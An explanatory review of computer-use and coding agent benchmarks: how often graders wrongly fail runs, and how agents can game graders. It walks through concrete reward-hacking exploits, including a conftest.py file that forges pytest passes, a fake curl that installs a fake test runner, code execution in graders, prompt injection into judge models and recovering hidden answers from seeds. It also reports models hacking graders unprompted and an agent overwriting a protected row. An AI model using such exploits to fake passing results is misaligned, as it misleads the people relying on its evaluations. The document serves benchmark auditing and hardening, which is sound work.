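Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record a failure. They took 150 published runs that scored zero, from five benchmarks. These were OSWorld; WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose web tasks require looking at images; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which asks questions that the agent must research on the open web.

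Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently read all 150 transcripts, including the screenshots. They sorted each run into one of four categories: genuine failure, false fail, broken task, or unclear from the evidence. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the judges had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. If the two human groups agreed on a label, it became final. If they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given them.

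Of the 150 FAIL verdicts in the sample, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. These comprised false fails (10.7% of the sample) and broken tasks (4.7%).

| Benchmark | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
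| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena hosts its own sites, so they do not change over time, but its answer matching rejected acceptable replies. In one run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, and the grader marked the answer wrong. AssistantBench's errors came from using the open web, where one agent looking for a restaurant met an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a Google CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. OSWorld had both kinds of fault. Its graders did not accept some valid alternative solutions, and one task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

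WorkArena's grader checks specific records and fields in ServiceNow, and the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs. With so few runs, the true error rate could still exceed 10%. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the rate for any single benchmark as precise.

The judgments were also uncertain. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they reviewed, which the team had chosen partly for their difficulty. Estimates of the grader's error rate on those runs ranged from 7.7% (Claude) to 20.2% (one of the human groups). The published interval accounts for sampling error but not for this disagreement. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so reviewers will miss many of a grader's mistakes if a benchmark publishes only text logs.

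Among the 122 genuine failures, only 13.9% came from errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control. Planning errors accounted for 35.2%. The most common single fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". The judges agreed less on causes than on verdicts, but the proportions suggest that even a low score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that an agent cannot use a mouse and keyboard.

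### How much a false fail hides

Suppose an agent scores 70% and 10.7% of its failures are false. Correcting them adds 0.107 × 30 = 3.2 points, so the agent really completed 73.2% of the tasks, provided that all its passes were true. The confidence interval for the false-fail figure, 6.7% to 16.6%, gives a correction of two to five points. Broken tasks account for another 1.4 points, though the agent might have failed those tasks even if they had worked.

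The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, whereas n in the formula for the observed score is a share of finished tasks. In this example, n is 3.2 ÷ 73.2, or about 4.4%. The 10.7% may also not hold for newer agents, because genuine failures become rarer as agents improve, and false ones can then make up more of the recorded failures.

Dong and colleagues checked no passes, so their audit shows that graders reject some good work but cannot show whether scores are too low or too high overall. In the example, false passes would cancel the hidden 3.2 points if they made up 4.6% of the agent's passes, and a larger share would make the 70% too high. OSWorld's zoom task shows that false passes can occur even without a deliberate attack on the grader. In coding, Yao and colleagues refuted 7.6% of passes on SWE-bench Verified, so a share above 4.6% would not be surprising.

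### OSWorld 2.0

An auditor who checks only the end state learns little about where a long run went wrong. Yi Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) breaks more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges to decide whether the agent met each one. The project checked these judges against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Subgoals show how far an agent got, but they can penalise a valid route that their writers did not foresee.

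OSWorld 2.0, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) released in June, also gives partial credit but still grades the final state, so agents can take different routes. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original OSWorld. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's guidelines, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and recover employee details from an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do, and it must ask the user, played by another model, about an inconsistency.

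The team hosts 31 websites itself so that they don't change over time. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the credit earned across these checkpoints, and full completion requires passing all of them. Programs check most of the result, and model judges determine 11.53% of the total score. Before release, two people completed each task, and the team looked for cases where the grader would reject correct work or give credit for work that wasn't done. For example, a grader that checks only the waypoints of a walking route would also accept a driving route.

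Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the first results, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Part of the drop is due to task length, since tasks take roughly 30 steps on OSWorld-Verified and 300 on this benchmark. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from a mistake would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. Real agents sometimes recover, but no model in the team's comparison by task length completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

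The tasks are also harder for reasons other than length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of those that take people less than 45 minutes. Agents dropped requirements stated at the start, missed messages that arrived midway, and guessed when they should have asked. Scripting also caused some errors. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, and in a purchasing task it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row.

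The low score on OSWorld 2.0 does not show that the 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified is wrong. That would require an auditor to find OSWorld-Verified runs that were incorrectly marked as passes. Epoch AI lists OSWorld 2.0 as a separate, harder benchmark, and an agent may be able to add page numbers to a document but not file the expense claim. The low score is, however, evidence against interpreting the 83.5% to mean that agents could do a day's office work.

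Scores have since risen quickly. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, with 44.3% full completion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores on the tasks that work without internet access. The tracking site Steel.dev collects developers' self-reported scores and notes the conditions under which they were obtained.

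| Model | Conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | First results, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline tasks | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline tasks | – | 70.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Offline tasks | – | 69.2% |

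Only the three offline rows are close to directly comparable. The June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. The choice of tasks also matters, and GPT-6 Astra's 76.9% is on a set of 52 that Aggarwal and colleagues selected. Snorkel AI's table even has two rows for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with full-completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%.

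## Finding where an agent can influence its own grade

Most of the wrong verdicts described so far came from graders that checked too little, too much or the wrong thing. A grader with perfect tests can still be wrong if the agent has altered something the grader relies on. The **trust boundary** is the line between what the agent can change and what the grader relies on. Auditors map it to find anything the grader relies on that the agent can change.

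An auditor starts from the verdict and works backwards through the inputs the grader used to compute it, such as a log, a file, a web page or a reply. For each input, the auditor asks which program wrote it, where that program ran, and whether the agent could have changed the input or the program before the grader used the input. The auditor also checks the programs that the grader calls, because a script that starts a test runner depends on that test runner being genuine. Stored answers need checking too, because an agent can exploit them just by reading them.

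The map also depends on what the auditor assumes. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, assumes that containers and virtual machines (two ways of isolating part of a computer) work as configured, and that benchmark authors write correct grading code. It does not assume that benchmarks run that code correctly, because many run their tests in the environment the agent has modified. The assumption about containers does not always hold, since agents with hacking skills have already escaped from some. The paper relies on others to fix those vulnerabilities.

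### SWE-bench's configuration-file flaw

SWE-bench has a flaw that a map of this kind reveals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe how it works (they are a different team from the one behind the ABA checker):

1. The pipeline applies the agent's patch to the project inside a container.
2. It restores the test files that the human developers changed in their pull request, so an agent gains nothing by editing those. It leaves alone any other file that the patch has added.
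3. It runs the tests in the same container with pytest, a common test runner for Python. Pytest automatically loads any file called `conftest.py` in the project's main folder, because developers use such files to configure their tests.
4. If the patch has added a file with that name, pytest loads it. The file can contain code that pytest calls after each test, and this code can change the recorded result from "failed" to "passed".
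5. The grader reads the log, finds a pass for every required test and marks the task as resolved.

The bug in the project is still there. The added file doesn't refer to any particular bug, so the same few lines work on task after task. Nothing is wrong with the tests themselves, and an auditor who read only the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions would not find the problem. It shows up once the auditor lists what the grader relies on:

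| What the grader relies on | Where it comes from | Can the agent's patch change it? |
|---|---|---|
| List of required tests | The benchmark's data, outside the container | No |
| Test files from the human pull request | A fresh copy in the container | No, the pipeline overwrites any changes |
| Other project files, including test settings | The container, after the patch | Yes |
| Test log | The test run in the container | Yes, through code that runs during the tests |

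In a comment in *Harness API*, which documents SWE-bench's code, the maintainers warn that a patch can use a `conftest.py` file to print its own "PASSED" lines. The code therefore compares the log with the exit status of the test command, which is zero if the command succeeded. If the status indicates a failure but the log doesn't list one, the task fails. But the exit status comes from a test process that has already loaded the agent's file, so it belongs in the same row of the table as the log. A forgery that kept the two consistent could still get through.

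A stronger remedy is to grade in a separate sandbox that the agent never had access to. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent evaluations, added this option in May. The task's author lists the files the grader needs, and Harbor copies only those into the grading sandbox. The grader can't inspect anything else, such as a program the agent left running, so the task must require the agent to save everything relevant to a file. Authors have to opt in, so existing tasks keep using the shared sandbox until someone changes them.

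For coding tasks, moving the files to a new sandbox may not be enough. A unit test has to run the agent's code, and if it loads that code into its own process, the code can still interfere with the result. A safer design runs the agent's code in one sandbox while a grader in another sends it inputs and checks the values it returns. The grader still has to read the agent's output, so some risk remains. *Who Grades the Agent?* lists malformed files and outputs that use up the grader's memory among the attacks defenders should still expect.

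### The eight flaw classes

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking on several benchmarks and sorted their causes into eight classes. The examples below describe the benchmarks before any repairs.

In an **isolation failure**, the agent and the grader share an environment or even a process. SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, runs both in one container where the agent has full administrator rights, so the agent can replace the test runner with a fake before the grader calls it. Running the grader in a separate container or virtual machine prevents this.

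**Trusting untrusted output** means accepting a result, log or file that the agent could have produced. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very long coding tasks, reads each score from a file in a folder the agent can write to. An agent can put a winning score there in advance, and that score stands if the test script stops early. The grader should calculate the result itself, outside the agent's environment, and ignore any score it finds inside that environment.

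**Answers shipped with the test** are reference solutions that the agent can reach during the run, on disk or online. The public code repository for NetArena, a benchmark of computer network management, contains all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its three applications. The builders have to keep the answers private and replace the exposed questions with new ones, because isolating the grader does not help.

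**Code execution in the grader** occurs when the grader runs the agent's text as a program. In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent replies with a list of values. The grader sent any reply that looked like a list to a Python function that executes its input. A single reply could therefore rewrite the code that compares the agent's answers with the correct ones, so that every later answer passed. A parser that accepts only plain data prevents this.

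**Injection into a judging model** exploits a similar mistake, with a language model in place of the Python interpreter. WebArena inserted the agent's reply into the judge's prompt without marking where it began or ended. A reply could claim that the rubric required a verdict of "correct", and the judge might treat that claim as an instruction. Builders can mark off the agent's text, require the verdict in a fixed format and check it against ordinary rules where possible. These measures reduce the risk but don't guarantee that the judge will ignore instructions in the reply.

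**Weak string matching** gives credit for replies that merely resemble or contain the answer, so short answers need an exact match. Some WebArena tasks accept any reply that contains the expected word, so a reply listing every number from 0 to 999 would pass whenever the answer is one of them. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an agent that gave the duration of a route as "45 + 8 minutes", which WebArena marked correct although the answer was 63 minutes.

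A **logic gap** is a path through the grading code that gives credit without making the intended check. MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. If its grader hit an error while scoring an entry, it returned an empty score, which later code did not treat as a failure. SWE-bench also had a logic gap, which its maintainers have closed. According to a comment in the code, without the fix, a patch that made the test runner skip every fail-to-pass test would have counted as fully resolved. Graders should treat a missing or abnormal result as a failure.

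**Excessive permissions** are powers that the agent's environment has but the task doesn't need. AgentBench's database tasks run in a container with administrator rights and access to the software that controls all the containers on the host machine. Comparing answers with a database requires neither. Builders should start with no permissions and add only those that a task requires.

The classes overlap, so counts of flaws by class are rough. Wang and colleagues put SWE-bench's configuration-file flaw under isolation failure in one part of their paper and under trusted output in another, and a third part adds logic gaps. The overlap is less of a problem when an auditor uses the classes as a checklist, since it doesn't matter which class leads them to the flaw.

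### How two harmless-looking flaws combine

MLE-bench splits the original Kaggle data into a part that the agent can train on and a hidden part for grading. File permissions stop the agent from opening the hidden answers. Two of the benchmark's design choices look harmless. It uses a fixed random seed, a number that makes a random split come out the same way each time, which is good practice because it lets others reproduce the data. The benchmark also allows internet access, which some agents need to reach the language model that runs them.

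The agent can recover the test labels without opening the files that contain them. It can read the script that prepared the data, download the original data from Kaggle, repeat the split with the same seed and submit the labels it gets. This requires both internet access and the seed, and a reviewer who considered either one alone could reasonably approve giving it to the agent.

WebArena stores the answers on the same computer that runs the agent's browser, and that browser can open local files as well as websites. An agent can therefore look up the answer to its task by typing the file's location into the address bar.

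Flaws can also do more damage together. AgentBench's code-execution flaw lets an agent change scores, and combined with the container's excessive permissions, it would also let the agent take over the host machine. Wang and colleagues therefore rate a permission by what it makes possible in combination with other flaws. Auditors can apply the same idea to the whole map by choosing a target, such as the answers, the verdict or the grading code, and looking for any sequence of permitted steps that reaches it.

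### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders, the **Agent-Eval Checklist**. It has seven groups:

| Group | Questions | Main checks | Flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep answers out of that environment, make test files read-only, copy the agent's work out before inspecting it | Isolation failure, shipped answers, trusted output |
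| Input handling | 4 | Never execute the agent's text, read it with a data parser, check its format | Code execution |
| Judging models | 5 | Mark off the agent's text, fix the format of the verdict, cross-check with rules | Injection |
| Scoring | 5 | Match short answers exactly, try the matcher on wrong answers, count crashed tasks in the total | Weak string matching |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Check the content of every type of task, confirm that the code calls its own validation functions, run a do-nothing agent | Logic gaps |
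| Permissions | 5 | Withhold administrator rights, control of other containers and unneeded internet access | Excessive permissions |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Review the scoring code as if the agent controlled every input, attack the whole pipeline | All |

The checklist does not rank the questions, but an auditor with limited time can. Running the do-nothing agent should come first because it takes little effort and requires no reading of code. The auditor should then establish where the grader runs. In the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, most flaws affected either one task or every task, and isolation failures tended to affect them all. Isolation failure or trusted output was among the main flaws in six of the ten. Where the grader runs also matters for later repairs, because the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the data the grader read came from a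 different user account, process or container than the agent's.

After that, the auditor should look for answers the agent can reach, including on the internet, since copying an answer takes no hacking skill. It is also worth searching the grading code early for functions that execute text as code, because the search is quick and Wang and colleagues found code execution to be the most severe class overall. String matching and judging prompts can wait, because their effects depend on the task and the judge, and the auditor may have to check them case by case.

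A benchmark could pass all 30 checks and still give many wrong verdicts, because none of the checks covers tests that reject correct patches or task descriptions that leave out requirements. OpenAI found these faults in many SWE-bench Pro tasks. Zhu and colleagues' checklist is better suited to finding them, so an auditor needs both sets of checks.

### What the eight classes could miss

Wang and colleagues confirmed that their classes cover every incident they had reviewed. This is a weak test because they derived the classes from those same incidents. They acknowledge that new kinds of evaluation may have flaws outside the list. Comparing the classes with another team's classification is more informative.

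Shao and colleagues sort what they call exposures by where a shortcut enters the protocol, and propose a design control for each of the five entry points. The third column below matches the entry points to the eight classes.

| Entry point | What gives the agent a shortcut | Nearest flaw classes | Design control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public solution or a famous best answer | Shipped answers, in part | Disguise where the task came from, make the solution impossible to recover |
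| Hidden state | Readable test data, or settings the agent should have had to infer | Shipped answers, isolation failure | Keep evaluation files physically separate |
| Generation mechanism | Predictable seeds, ordering or templates | None | Hide or vary them |
| Interaction feedback | Scores or error messages that reveal the target | None | Limit what the feedback reveals |
| Evaluation pipeline | A grader that the agent can change or bypass, or that credits invalid work | Most of the others | Validate submissions, reset the environment, attack the scorer |

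Excessive permissions have no separate entry point because they mostly give access to other entry points. The two rows with no matching class are a larger difference.

Shao and colleagues give examples of both. In one, an agent had to write a program that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns which is best. The benchmark generated the payoffs from a seed. The agent's program tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data from the first round, then used that seed to pick the best option in every later round. It scored a perfect 1.0, whereas a genuine strategy scored about 0.4. In another, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The data happened to list causes before their effects, and relying on this order raised a program's score from 0.018 to 0.639.

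Feedback can reveal as much as a predictable seed. While EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, was being built, an agent made more than 400 submissions and used the error reported for each case to reconstruct the hidden targets.

The agent did not tamper with the grader or open a private file in any of these cases. It controlled only what it was supposed to control, so reviewing the scoring code as if it controlled every input would probably not have exposed them. None of the 30 questions covers seeds, the order of the data or repeated feedback. An auditor should therefore add a question to the map about whether the agent could predict or work out each thing the task is meant to hide.

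A fourth example falls between the two classifications. A benchmark ran a program once as a warm-up, then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program saved its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Shao and colleagues place this under the evaluation pipeline, and one could stretch Wang and colleagues' "logic gap" to include it. But storing results for reuse is ordinary programming, and only someone who knows that the inputs repeat can see the problem.

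It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Shao and colleagues constructed the seed, ordering and warm-up examples to test their method, using tasks from the benchmark MLS-Bench. When they audited 139 ordinary runs on a version of that benchmark, they found no misleading scores. In the audits with complete records, 303 of 352 misleading runs (86.1%) relied on an answer source. Seven exploited the way the benchmark generated its tasks, and none exploited feedback.

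The 86.1% is weak evidence about agent benchmarks in general, though. The other benchmarks in the study had only 100 positive runs in total, so at least 252 of the 352 must come from Frontier Science, a set of research questions. In most of its misleading runs, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied the solution.

The picture changes if one counts flawed tasks instead of misleading runs. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, has 36 tasks, and Shao and colleagues found a shortcut in 24 of them:

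| Entry point | AutoLab tasks |
|---|---|
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 |
| Hidden state | 8 |
| Answer source | 4 |
| Generation mechanism | 1 |
| Interaction feedback | 0 |
| No shortcut found | 12 |

Of the 24 flawed tasks here, 19 had readable hidden data or a weakness in the evaluation pipeline. Wang and colleagues' eight classes cover these flaws much better than they cover predictable seeds. The classes are also more useful for reading a grader's code, because the single heading "evaluation pipeline" gives an auditor little idea of what to look for. The five entry points are more useful for examining how a benchmark generates its tasks and what information it gives the agent during the task.

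In one of the flawed AutoLab tasks, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The expected number of matches and a checksum of the correct output were in a folder the agent could read, and a program that just returned those two values would have finished almost instantly. The agent wrote a genuine program without using them, so its score was not misleading. Shao and colleagues still recommend moving the values where agents cannot read them, because a benchmark should not depend on agents not taking the shortcut.

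## Attacking a benchmark before its scores are published

A **proactive audit** is a search for flaws in a benchmark before anyone publishes scores from it. A map of the trust boundary gives the auditor a list of suspected flaws. To find out which ones matter, the auditor can build and run an **exploit**, a working method of using a flaw to raise the score. An exploit's **hack rate** is the share of the benchmark's tasks that it passes without solving them.

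### How BenchJack works

Wang and colleagues, who devised the eight flaw classes, automated this procedure in a program called BenchJack. It steers an ordinary coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) through three main stages.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code to find the command that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files and the environment where a tested agent would work. It maps the trust boundary, lists every task by its identifier so that it can link later findings to the tasks they affect, and estimates the cost of a full run.

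The agent then runs the flaw scan, marking each of the eight classes as present, absent or uncertain, with evidence from the code. Static tools, which inspect code without running it, speed this up. One searches for risky patterns, such as functions that execute text as code. Others look for excessive permissions in container settings or trace the files that pass between agent and grader. These tools often miss logic errors, so the agent also has to read the code. It records each flaw in a ledger, with its severity and the tasks it affects.

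In the last stage, exploit construction, the agent writes a script that runs the benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. If the benchmark includes working agent software, a simple program replaces the language model and returns prepared replies, so nothing in the run could solve a task legitimately. The agent then revises the exploit to pass more tasks.

An exploit counts only if it follows these rules:

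- It starts the evaluation through the official entry point, which is the command that the benchmark's instructions tell users to run.
- It uses the benchmark's default agent software, or a minimal agent with no extra tools.
- It relies only on information that a model could see, and actions that a model could take, during a real run.
- It does not change the benchmark's files before the run starts or depend on a user's mistake in setting it up.

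The rules are meant to exclude cheating by the developer who submits a score. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A developer who controls the run can always give the agent the answers, and no repair to the grader can prevent that.

Some of BenchJack's exploits appear to break these rules. Its instructions forbid the agent to cheat by downloading files, yet the MLE-bench exploit downloads the original Kaggle data. In the WebArena exploit, the program that plays the agent also answers on behalf of the judging model and returns "correct", which a real agent could not do. It could still open the file of stored answers and repeat them, which should be enough to pass the 335 of 812 tasks that WebArena grades only by matching text, but the result for the other 477 is less certain.

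### Results on ten benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading method | Main flaw | Passed by the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Tests | Trusted output | 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Tests and log parser | Isolation failure, trusted output | 731 |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | Tests and scoring script | Isolation failure, trusted output | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | Tests | Isolation failure | 241 of 241 |
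| SkillsBench | 88 | Tests | Isolation failure | 79 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | Script | Shipped answers, logic gap | 74 |
| OSWorld | 369 | Script | Trusted output | 369 |
| WebArena | 812 | Page checks and judging model | Shipped answers, weak string matching | 812 |
| NetArena | 5,030 | Script | Code execution | 5,000 |
| AgentBench | 903 | Varies by task | Code execution | 300 |

The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database tasks. The nine misses on SkillsBench came from container-loading errors, so they are not evidence that its grader blocked the attack. In the Terminal-Bench row, Wang and colleagues list 89 tasks, the size of version 2.0, but report 241 successes out of 241, so the attack probably ran on a different collection of tasks.

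BenchJack also reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks, but that total is a poor measure of how far anyone could inflate a score. A flaw in one SWE-bench Verified task can raise the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the configuration-file flaw can raise it by up to 100. If the maintainers fixed 50 single-task flaws but not the configuration-file flaw, the hack rate would still be 100%.

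A flaw in a single task can affect the whole benchmark. One OSWorld task asks the agent to change the list of favourite applications on the desktop. To check the result, the grader reads the list from the agent's machine and runs it as code on its own machine. An agent can therefore put code in the list that overwrites the scores of all the other tasks. Auditors should rank flaws by how many task scores each one can change.

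### The April 2026 audits

The Berkeley group published two audits in April 2026, a month before the BenchJack paper. One covered 13 benchmarks and listed 45 confirmed exploits. The other was the audit of eight benchmarks that Buntz reported. Its agent reached or nearly reached 100% on six of them, and scored about 98% on the question-answering benchmark GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

The three audits covered different sets of benchmarks and counted different things, so the figures of 45 and 219 don't show a trend. The 45 are working exploits, while the 219 are weaknesses, many of which had not been tested with an exploit. The change in OSWorld's hack rate, from 73% in April to 100% in May, is more informative. A better attack is enough to explain the rise, because a hack rate measures only the share of tasks that one attacker managed to exploit. The share that could be exploited may be higher.

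### An audit without the grader's code

A separate team, Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Fewshot, gave its attackers less information. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received the task description and a prompt to look for shortcuts, but could not see the grader's code. The models found exploits for 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

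*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected the data it had released in April. The team first ran more than 40,000 trials, using a judging model to separate hacks from honest solutions, and found at least one hack in 395 tasks. It then attacked those tasks again with more attempts and confirmed 331 as hackable. By June, the count had fallen to 323.

In one task from a collection called SETA, the agent must set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents faked this in three ways. They built empty software packages with the required names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Blocking one method leaves the other two open. The most common kind of exploit in the data, found in 2,243 of 3,632 successful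 hacks, was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

This project's hack rates need to be read with care. The total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two collections, so the team attacked 1,860 different tasks, and the 323 hacked tasks are 17% of those. A larger discrepancy appeared in October, when *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported the same number of hacks, 3,632, but across 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%). This does not fit the April account, in which the hacks came from a stage that covered only 395 tasks.

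The lower figures may be too low, and 13 out of 89 is best read as a minimum. In a later experiment in the June paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked 77 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each and passed 43, although the audit had found only 28 of the 77 hackable. Some of those passes were honest solutions, but the judge classified only about a tenth of passing attacks across the whole experiment that way.

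### Why the two audits disagree about Terminal-Bench

BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task it attacked, whereas Zhong and colleagues found exploits for about 15% of version 2.0. BenchJack had read the grader's code, and it attacked machinery that the tasks share. Its exploit works like this:

1. During the run, the agent replaces `curl`, a standard download program, with a fake.
2. After the run, the grader's test script calls `curl` in the same container to download an installer for its testing software.
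3. The fake `curl` supplies a fake installer, which installs a fake test runner.
4. The fake runner prints passing results and writes a full score to the file that holds the verdict.

None of these steps depends on the task, so one exploit passes every task. The exploits in *Terminal Wrench*, however, are specific to their tasks, so an attacker has to find a new one each time. For example, a script that prints three screen resolutions is no use for any other task.

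Zeng and colleagues measured how much the grader's code helps an attacker. They selected 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and had three models attack each one, with and without access to that code. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded before any repairs.

| Attacking model | Without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% |
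| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% |

All three models could hack nearly every task when they had the code. Without it, the hack rate depended heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5 came close to the rate the others reached with the code. A low hack rate measured without the code may therefore not hold for the next generation of models.

Some exploits are hard to find without the code. KernelBench scores agents' programs for graphics chips by their speedup over a reference program. One attacker read in the grader's code that the speedup was the ratio of the two programs' running times, so it slowed the reference program down and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers without the code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts.

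An auditor can reasonably give attackers a public benchmark's grading code, even though a tested agent does not receive it, because the code is usually online. *Who Grades the Agent?* assumes that an agent may know the code from its training data or from a site it can reach during the run. For a private benchmark, an attack without the code is closer to what a tested agent could do, although an auditor who wants a margin of safety would still supply it.

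### Whether a hackable benchmark has inflated scores

The main objection to these audits is that a high hack rate shows only that someone could earn a score dishonestly. Wang and colleagues accept this. They did not show that leading models use such exploits in normal evaluations, and they add that some exploits might be hard for a model to construct.

BenchJack measures the hack rate, h, but not u, the share of unfinished tasks on which the agent actually tries the exploit. If the agent is equally likely to try it on any unfinished task, the exploit adds (1 − c)hu to the observed score, where c is the agent's true success rate. With a true success rate of 60% and a hack rate of 100%, the exploit adds 0.4 points if u is 1% and 12 points if u is 30%.

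Wang and colleagues reply that other researchers have caught models hacking graders without being told to, so u is above zero for some models on some benchmarks. The audit by Zhong and colleagues partly addresses the doubt about difficulty, because its attackers built their own exploits without seeing the grader. However, those attackers were told to cheat, so the audit shows that models can hack many graders but not how often they would choose to. Neither reply shows that any particular published score is inflated.

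To establish that, an auditor has to obtain the transcripts of the runs behind the score, search all of them for exploits, and recalculate the score without the passes that exploits earned. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did this for *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks. Before release, they told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, sometimes with access to the grader's source code. Fourteen models then made eight attempts at each task, and the team audited all 2,912 runs. They set a run's score to zero if the model had cheated intentionally and the exploit had made it into the submitted work.

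This changed eight scores, or 0.3% of the total, but no model's rank. Even if all eight had been full marks for one model, they would have added less than four points to its average. So on this benchmark, cheating that the audit could detect made almost no difference to the leaderboard. But the builders had attacked the benchmark before release and kept the grader separate from the agent's workspace, so the result can't be extended to the ten benchmarks in BenchJack's table.

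A model's developer can run a similar check on its own results. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used were hackable to some degree, because agents could find solutions in a project's stored history or on the web. Poolside removed the histories, ran its models, and then searched every run for these strategies, finding no significant reward hacking. This is reasonable evidence for Poolside's own scores, though a search for known strategies would miss new ones. The result doesn't apply to other developers who ran the same benchmarks with the histories in place.

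Shao and colleagues measured inflation more directly, in five paired comparisons of scores with and without a shortcut. The shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 to a score with a maximum of 1. The smallest increase was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The team chose cases where it had already confirmed a shortcut, so the comparisons show how large the inflation can be on a task, but not how common it is.

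Researchers can also estimate u by planting shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two, a hidden solution and readable tests, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so researchers can count how often agents take them. Agents may treat a planted file differently from an accidental flaw.

All of these methods depend on good records, but transcripts do not show which folders the agent's environment shared with other parts of the pipeline or how the grader arrived at the reward. *BenchShield* (2026) describes software that records these details during the run, which would help an auditor tell a genuine pass from a forged one.

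### Cost and false findings

Wang and colleagues warn that BenchJack can be expensive to run on large benchmarks. The tool can instead test a sample of five to ten tasks, though their published results come from full runs. A sample is enough to demonstrate a flaw in shared infrastructure, but it will miss most flaws in individual tasks. *Terminal Wrench* drew on 40,000 trials, more than 20 per task.

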